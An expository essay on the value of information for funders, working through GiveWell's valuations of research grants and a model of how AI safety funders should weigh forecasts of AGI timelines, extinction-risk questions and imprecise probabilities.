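Sam Nolan's *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* (Effective Altruism Forum, 30 August 2022) describes a case at the other extreme, where perfect information is worth almost nothing. GiveDirectly gives cash to very poor households. The charity evaluator GiveWell used GiveDirectly as a benchmark and expected the other charities it funded to do at least ten times as much good per dollar. Nolan calculated what it would be worth to know GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness exactly before choosing between it and those charities. Nolan found that this knowledge would be worth buying only if the sum at stake were at least 7 trillion times its cost. For a decision about $1 billion, that would justify spending at most about a hundredth of a cent.

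The calculation relies on Nolan's own model of the uncertainty about GiveDirectly, in which GiveDirectly almost never does better than the others are expected to do, so learning exactly how well it does would almost never change where the money goes. A commenter agreed that GiveDirectly would almost certainly not come out ahead, but thought that the figure of 7 trillion came from confusing confidence within a model with confidence in the model itself. This is a fair criticism, because if there were one chance in a thousand that the model was badly wrong and GiveDirectly was really 20% better than the rest, the information would be worth up to $200,000 to the same $1 billion decision.

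In November 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate for GiveDirectly to three or four times the old figure, according to its *University of Oxford — Support for GiveDirectly General Equilibrium RCT in Malawi* (2025). A study in Kenya had found that the cash also brought large benefits to people who didn't receive it. Even after this revision GiveDirectly fell far short of ten times the benchmark, so Nolan was right that better information would not have changed where the money went.

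The decision has since changed, because GiveWell now has a lower bar, six times the old benchmark, for programmes that mainly raise incomes. An improved version of GiveDirectly's programme might meet it. In January 2025 GiveWell gave $491,700 towards a trial of cash transfers to 110,000 adults in Malawi, partly to see whether the Kenyan result holds in a poorer place. In November 2025 it gave about $4.6 million for pilots of three new versions of the programme.

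### How GiveWell values a study

GiveWell estimates what a particular study is worth (the EVSI), not the ceiling. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes this estimate as one input into decisions about research funding. *How does research affect philanthropy?* (Brown) gives the example of a $2 million trial with a 30% chance of a good result. After a good result, GiveWell would move $10 million a year for ten years from programmes that do 10 times as much good as cash to one that does 11 times as much. The expected gain is equivalent to giving away $30 million in cash, or about $24 million after discounting. That makes the trial 12 times as good as cash, slightly better than the usual programmes. With a 20% chance of a good result, it would be only 8 times as good as cash and not worth funding on these grounds.

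GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the three pilots. As ordinary aid they score 4 to 6 times the benchmark, but GiveWell put the value of the option to expand them at 12 times. It estimated a 60% chance that it would fund the Malawi version after the pilot, which is part of a randomised trial. The chances were lower for Mozambique (40%) and Uganda (25%), where the pilots are not randomised. GiveWell also published dated forecasts of whether it will fund each version, so outsiders can later check its credences, which they can't do in the hen example.

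An earlier grant shows how rough these models can be. GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine — RCT of Eyeglass Provision* (2024) values a $4.8 million trial of glasses for workers in India and Kenya at 13 times cash. In the underlying spreadsheet, GiveWell gives a 54% to 70% chance that the trial won't change its funding decisions, and attributes 70% of the trial's value to moving money away from glasses after a bad result.

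However, the spreadsheet seems to count some probabilities twice. In the middle scenario, GiveWell has a 70% chance of spending $34.4 million a year on glasses if there is no trial. The spreadsheet uses this 70% once to reduce the sum that a bad result would redirect, from $34.4 million to $24 million, and again to reduce the chance of redirecting it, from 29% to 20%. It also applies the 30% chance of not funding glasses twice. Counting each probability once would double the value of the trial, and half of that value would come from good results.

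Some of GiveWell's past studies have clearly changed its funding. Brown reports that a $4 million trial of cash incentives for vaccination in Nigeria found an effect 1.7 times as large as GiveWell had expected, and led to more than $100 million in further grants. GiveWell also put $250,000 into a trial of No Lean Season, a programme to encourage seasonal migration. The results were poor, and GiveWell dropped the programme, which would probably have received $5 million a year. GiveWell chose these examples itself, so they don't show how often a study changes nothing.

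GiveWell spent about $39 million in 2025 on 18 grants made specifically to gain information, according to its *Podcast Episode 26* (2026). That is about 9% of the $427 million that GiveWell (2026) directed in its 2025 reporting year. Some grants are too small to be worth modelling. For example, GiveWell's *University of Basel — Scoping the Feasibility of Measuring Under-5 Mortality Effects* (2025) gives no estimate for a $9,860 grant, which came from a joint call with Coefficient Giving for research that could change funding decisions.

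The sums that research could redirect are growing. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 to 2028 at $4.5 billion, including $2 billion to expand GiveWell's malaria work. GiveWell is supporting a trial in Malawi of drugs to prevent malaria because it is unsure how well they work in eastern and southern Africa (GiveWell, 2026). If the trial led it to move $200 million to programmes that were 10% better, the gain would be worth another $20 million in grants.

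GiveWell has also used research on a question similar to the foundation head's. In 2019 it valued preventing the death of a child under five at 47 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. Brown reports that a survey of beneficiaries' preferences gave 143 by one method and 318 by another, and that GiveWell raised its figure to 100 in 2020. The two survey estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and how much weight to give people's own preferences is itself a moral question.

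## A funder of AI safety work choosing what to study

A funder of AI safety work (research and policy meant to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe) can't run a trial of the catastrophe, the way GiveWell can test a programme in one country before paying for it in another. The funder can still pay for forecasts, especially of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, and the probability distributions people give for its arrival are called AI timelines. The funder should spend quickly if AGI is near, but can invest the money and have more to spend later if AGI is decades away.

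### What accurate timelines are worth to a spending schedule

In 2022 Tristan Cook built a model of this choice for a single funder who pays for all the work on AI risk. The funder sets how much to spend each year on research and on getting its ideas adopted. Cook scored each schedule by the probability that AGI goes well, discounted so that success counts for less the later it comes. The model compares short timelines, with a median of 2027, and medium timelines, with a median of 2039. Each has its own best schedule:

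| | Score if timelines are short | Score if timelines are medium |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule made for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Schedule made for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

The wrong schedule loses 0.035 if timelines are short and 0.045 if they are medium. So a funder who was sure of medium timelines, and then learned that they were short, could raise its score by 20%. In the opposite case the gain is 35%. (Cook's summary gives the larger gain to the first case, which doesn't fit these scores.)

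Cook did not calculate an EVPI, but the rule for two acts and two states gives one. If p is the credence in short timelines,

EVPI = min[0.035p, 0.045(1 − p)]

At even credences, perfect information is worth 0.0175, a tenth of the 0.175 the funder could expect from the medium schedule. Its value peaks at just under 0.02, when the credence in short timelines is 56%, and falls to 0.0045 at 90%. To convert these values into dollars, the funder has to know what its money would achieve elsewhere. If $100 million of ordinary safety grants added 0.01 to the score, and further grants did equally well, the funder should pay at most $175 million at even credences to learn whether timelines are short.

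Cook concluded that work on timelines has the greatest potential for people already highly convinced that timelines are short. These people would gain the most if they turned out to be wrong, but a funder who is 90% sure that timelines are short sees only a 10% chance of that, and so should pay little to check. An outsider who thinks short timelines are 50% likely would expect the same funder to gain 0.0225 from learning the truth. That is more than the EVPI at any credence, for the same reason that a trial can be worth more than the EVPI when doctors are using the wrong treatment.

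The funder could also choose a schedule between these two. A compromise might have a higher expected score than either while the funder is unsure, but the short schedule is still best if timelines are short, and the medium one if they are medium. Compromises can therefore raise the expected score of choosing now but not of choosing once timelines are known, so they can lower the EVPI but not raise it. Being able to revise the schedule as evidence comes in has the same effect.

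Real research would be worth less than perfect information. With even credences and only these two schedules to choose from, a study that picked the right timelines 80% of the time would be worth 0.0095, about half as much as perfect information. A study that was right less than 56% of the time would be worth nothing.

The ceiling applies to a study that only helps tell short timelines from medium ones. Knowing which distribution is right would still leave the date uncertain, since even the medium one has a quarter of its probability on dates up to 2030, so learning the exact date could be worth more than the ceiling.

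It also applies only to the spending schedule. Cook's second model is about when people and teams should stop building up their capacity and use it on urgent work. In that model, the wrong plan loses 0.021 if timelines are short and 0.069 if they are medium. The EVPI is therefore 0.0105 at even credences, which is lower than for the spending schedule, and 0.0069 at 90% credence in short timelines, which is higher. Timelines research could also affect careers, laws and the choice of projects, and its value across all these decisions could be much more than 0.02.

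Learning the truth about AI timelines is worth less for some decisions. Cook thought that spending on AI risk in 2022 was far below the best schedule even for medium timelines. A small funder who agreed would have wanted to spend faster whether timelines were short or medium, so learning which was true would have been worth nothing to its choice between spending now and saving.

### Timelines in late 2026

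A funder using the model now would need new distributions, because forecasts have changed a lot since 2022. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly updates its timelines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly again by August.

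The next change was larger. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

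Other experts expect AGI much later. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The two groups are forecasting different things, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 overstates their disagreement. Still, a funder who doesn't know which group to believe may be at least as uncertain as Cook's funder was.

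### Finding questions that would change people's minds

A funder could look for specific events that would reveal how dangerous AI is, rather than asking about timelines in general. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute tested for finding such events. The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability. The institute turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for settling them.

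Eight superforecasters then rated how informative the questions were. They gave all 75 about a minute each and spent longer on a shortlist. Suppose a forecaster's probability of extinction is p now, would be p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no, and the chance of a yes is c. The question's "percentage of maximum value of information" is

100 × [c K(p₁, p) + (1 − c) K(p₀, p)] / H(p)

where

K(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

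H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

K measures how far an answer shifts the forecaster's estimate, and the top line averages this over the two answers. H, the entropy, is how uncertain the forecaster is now. A question that settled whether extinction would happen would score 100%. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1%, and an event with a 10% chance would raise it to 5%. The question of whether that event will happen scores only 9%, even though the event would raise the estimate fivefold.

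The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. These were some of the results:

| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause deaths on a large scale by 2050, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel or housing by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
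| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence? | Platforms | 0.28% |

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage isn't surprising, since the interview questions were written to be informative about extinction and the platform questions became popular for other reasons. One strong opinion can also raise the average a lot in a group of eight.

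The scores depend heavily on who gives them. A separate group of 11 experts, whose average estimate of the risk of extinction was 17%, gave a score of nearly 15% to the question of whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070. The superforecasters, whose average estimate was 0.25%, gave it 0.37%.

### When an informative question is worth money

The scores measure an expected change in belief, which is also the value of information for one particular decision. In that decision, the forecaster must state a probability of extinction and receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The forecaster does best by stating their true credence, and the EVPI is H(p). The formula's numerator is the value of the answer to the question, and the percentage is that value as a share of the EVPI.

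A funder choosing between grants faces a different decision and may rank the questions differently. Suppose the risk is 1%, a safety grant is worth one unit for every percentage point of risk, and the best other grant is always worth two units. One event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 5%. Another has a 0.5% chance and would raise it to 50%. The question about the less likely event has the higher score, 15% against 9%. But the question about the more likely event is worth more to the funder, who would gain three units from a yes one time in ten, or 0.3 on average, compared with 0.24 for the other question. If the best other grant were worth six units, the question about the more likely event would still score 9% but would be worth nothing, because the funder would choose the other grant whatever the answer.

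The funder also needs to know what its grants would cause. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader asked why experts thought extinction more likely after a "warning shot", since a frightening incident might also lead people to take more care. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) illustrates the general problem with an election. A party might be more likely to win when the economy is bad, so a forecast of the economy if it wins doesn't show whether its victory would harm the economy. The funder can value a piece of news using only forecasts of this conditional kind, but to decide what to do after hearing it, the funder needs a forecast of what each grant would change.

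Superforecasters' record on AI is also a reason to doubt their ratings. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, though they still expected progress to be too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. According to Todd, it seems to have solved one in September. Todd's evidence concerns capabilities and revenue, not extinction, but a forecaster who thinks rapid progress very unlikely will usually see little value in asking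 about it.

Forecasts of this kind may soon be much cheaper. According to Alexander, specialised AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But calculating a value of information requires conditional forecasts, and the systems did significantly worse on those in a test about a year earlier.

### Questions that could wait for better AI

Forethought, a research group that works on AI strategy, argues that funders and researchers should postpone many questions, because there are more open questions than people to work on them and AI will at some point make the capacity for strategic research a hundred times larger. Forethought guesses that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Research done now on a question that can wait until then might be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems. Forethought would give priority to decisions that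 people must make sooner, such as how to adapt checks and balances as AI enters government. It would postpone many questions about space governance, the welfare of AI systems and the alignment of superintelligence, after a brief first look in case AI doesn't provide the expected help.

A commenter replied that this depends on how likely the help is. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing, working on the question now loses only about half its value. The best project on a late question may easily be more than twice as good as the best on an early one, in which case it should still come first. With a 90% chance of help, work done now keeps only about a tenth of its value, but the commenter thought such confidence was hard to justify, because AI might become good at engineering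 long before it is good at philosophy, or outsiders might not get access to the best systems.

Forethought's side accepted the arithmetic but thought that more than 90% was often reasonable. It compared the question to a prediction, made before the industrial revolution, that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. It also pointed out that work done now matters mainly if the help doesn't come, so the value of that work depends on how much anyone could achieve without the help.

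Neither side calculated an EVPI, but the argument shows what one leaves out. EVPI compares knowing the truth with never learning it before the choice. If the chance of getting the answer free and in time is q, the most that the truth can be worth now is

(1 − q) × EVPI if no help comes

Suppose the answer would be worth $10 million to a funder's decision if help comes and $30 million if it doesn't, perhaps because mistakes are harder to correct without help. If q is 50%, the average EVPI is $20 million, but the funder should pay at most $15 million to know now. If q is 90%, it should pay at most $3 million. If the funder has to act before any help could arrive, q is zero and it should pay up to the full EVPI. Another commenter gave the example of defences against biological threats, which take time to build however good the advice becomes.

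### When the probabilities or payoffs are unclear

All these calculations need a credence, and a funder may feel unable to choose one. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) instead starts from a set of probability distributions that all fit the evidence and calculates the EVPI for each. If a study costs more than the highest result, the funder can reject it without settling on a distribution.

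Across a set of credences, the lowest EVPI is always at an extreme, but the highest can be in the middle. This is because EVPI is the smallest of the acts' expected losses, and each of these changes in a straight line as the credence changes. In Cook's model, if the credence in short timelines could be anything from 10% to 90%, the EVPI is 0.0035 at one end and 0.0045 at the other, so a funder who checked only the ends would miss the peak of almost 0.02. In Iskandar's worked example, the highest figure at the extremes is £349 and the true maximum is £514. For partial information or an imperfect study, even the lowest value can be in the middle.

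A funder who wants a single figure needs a rule for acting on a range of probabilities. One cautious rule is to choose the act with the best worst-case expected result. In Cook's model, with the same range of credences, a funder using this rule would follow the medium schedule, which scores at least 0.1726 on average. Knowing the truth would raise that minimum to 0.1761, so perfect information would be worth 0.0035, the lowest value in its range.

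Under this rule, information can also be worth more than the EVPI calculated at any credence. Iskandar gives the example of a choice between two bets. One pays 1 in the first of two states and loses 1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. The EVPI ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the probabilities of the states. But the cautious chooser can guarantee no better than −1 without information and is sure of 1 with it, a gain of 2. (If the chooser could toss a coin to pick a bet, the guarantee would rise to 0 and the gain would fall to 1.) The proof that no study is worth more than perfect information still works if the chooser values both by the same rule. But a cautious chooser who took the top of the ordinary EVPI range as the limit might reject a study worth buying.

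Sometimes the funder can't specify the payoffs either. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask how many times larger perfect information could make the expected payoff, for any non-negative payoffs. Their example is a buyer who can't tell whether a used car is good or bad, when the two are equally likely. If buying a good car and refusing a bad one are each worth 1, and mistakes are worth nothing, an inspection doubles the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1. No other non-negative payoffs would make the ratio higher.

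For a single choice, the largest possible ratio is the number of acts or the number of states, whichever is smaller. With m acts, the expected payoff of choosing with knowledge can't exceed the sum of the acts' expected payoffs, so the best act must earn at least 1/m of that payoff with knowledge. A similar argument works for states. Berker and colleagues prove that the largest ratio is a whole number for any series of decisions in which the chooser remembers earlier moves and observations. Computing it is hard in general (the problem is NP-complete), but there is a fast method when the chooser never has more than a few situations to tell apart.

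Cook's funder has two states, short and medium timelines, so knowing which is right can at most double its score, however many schedules it could choose from. At even credences, the most it could gain over the medium schedule is therefore 0.175, ten times the 0.0175 calculated from the actual scores. The bound is loose because it also covers cases where the wrong schedule achieves nothing, while in Cook's model the wrong schedule still achieves most of what the right one would.
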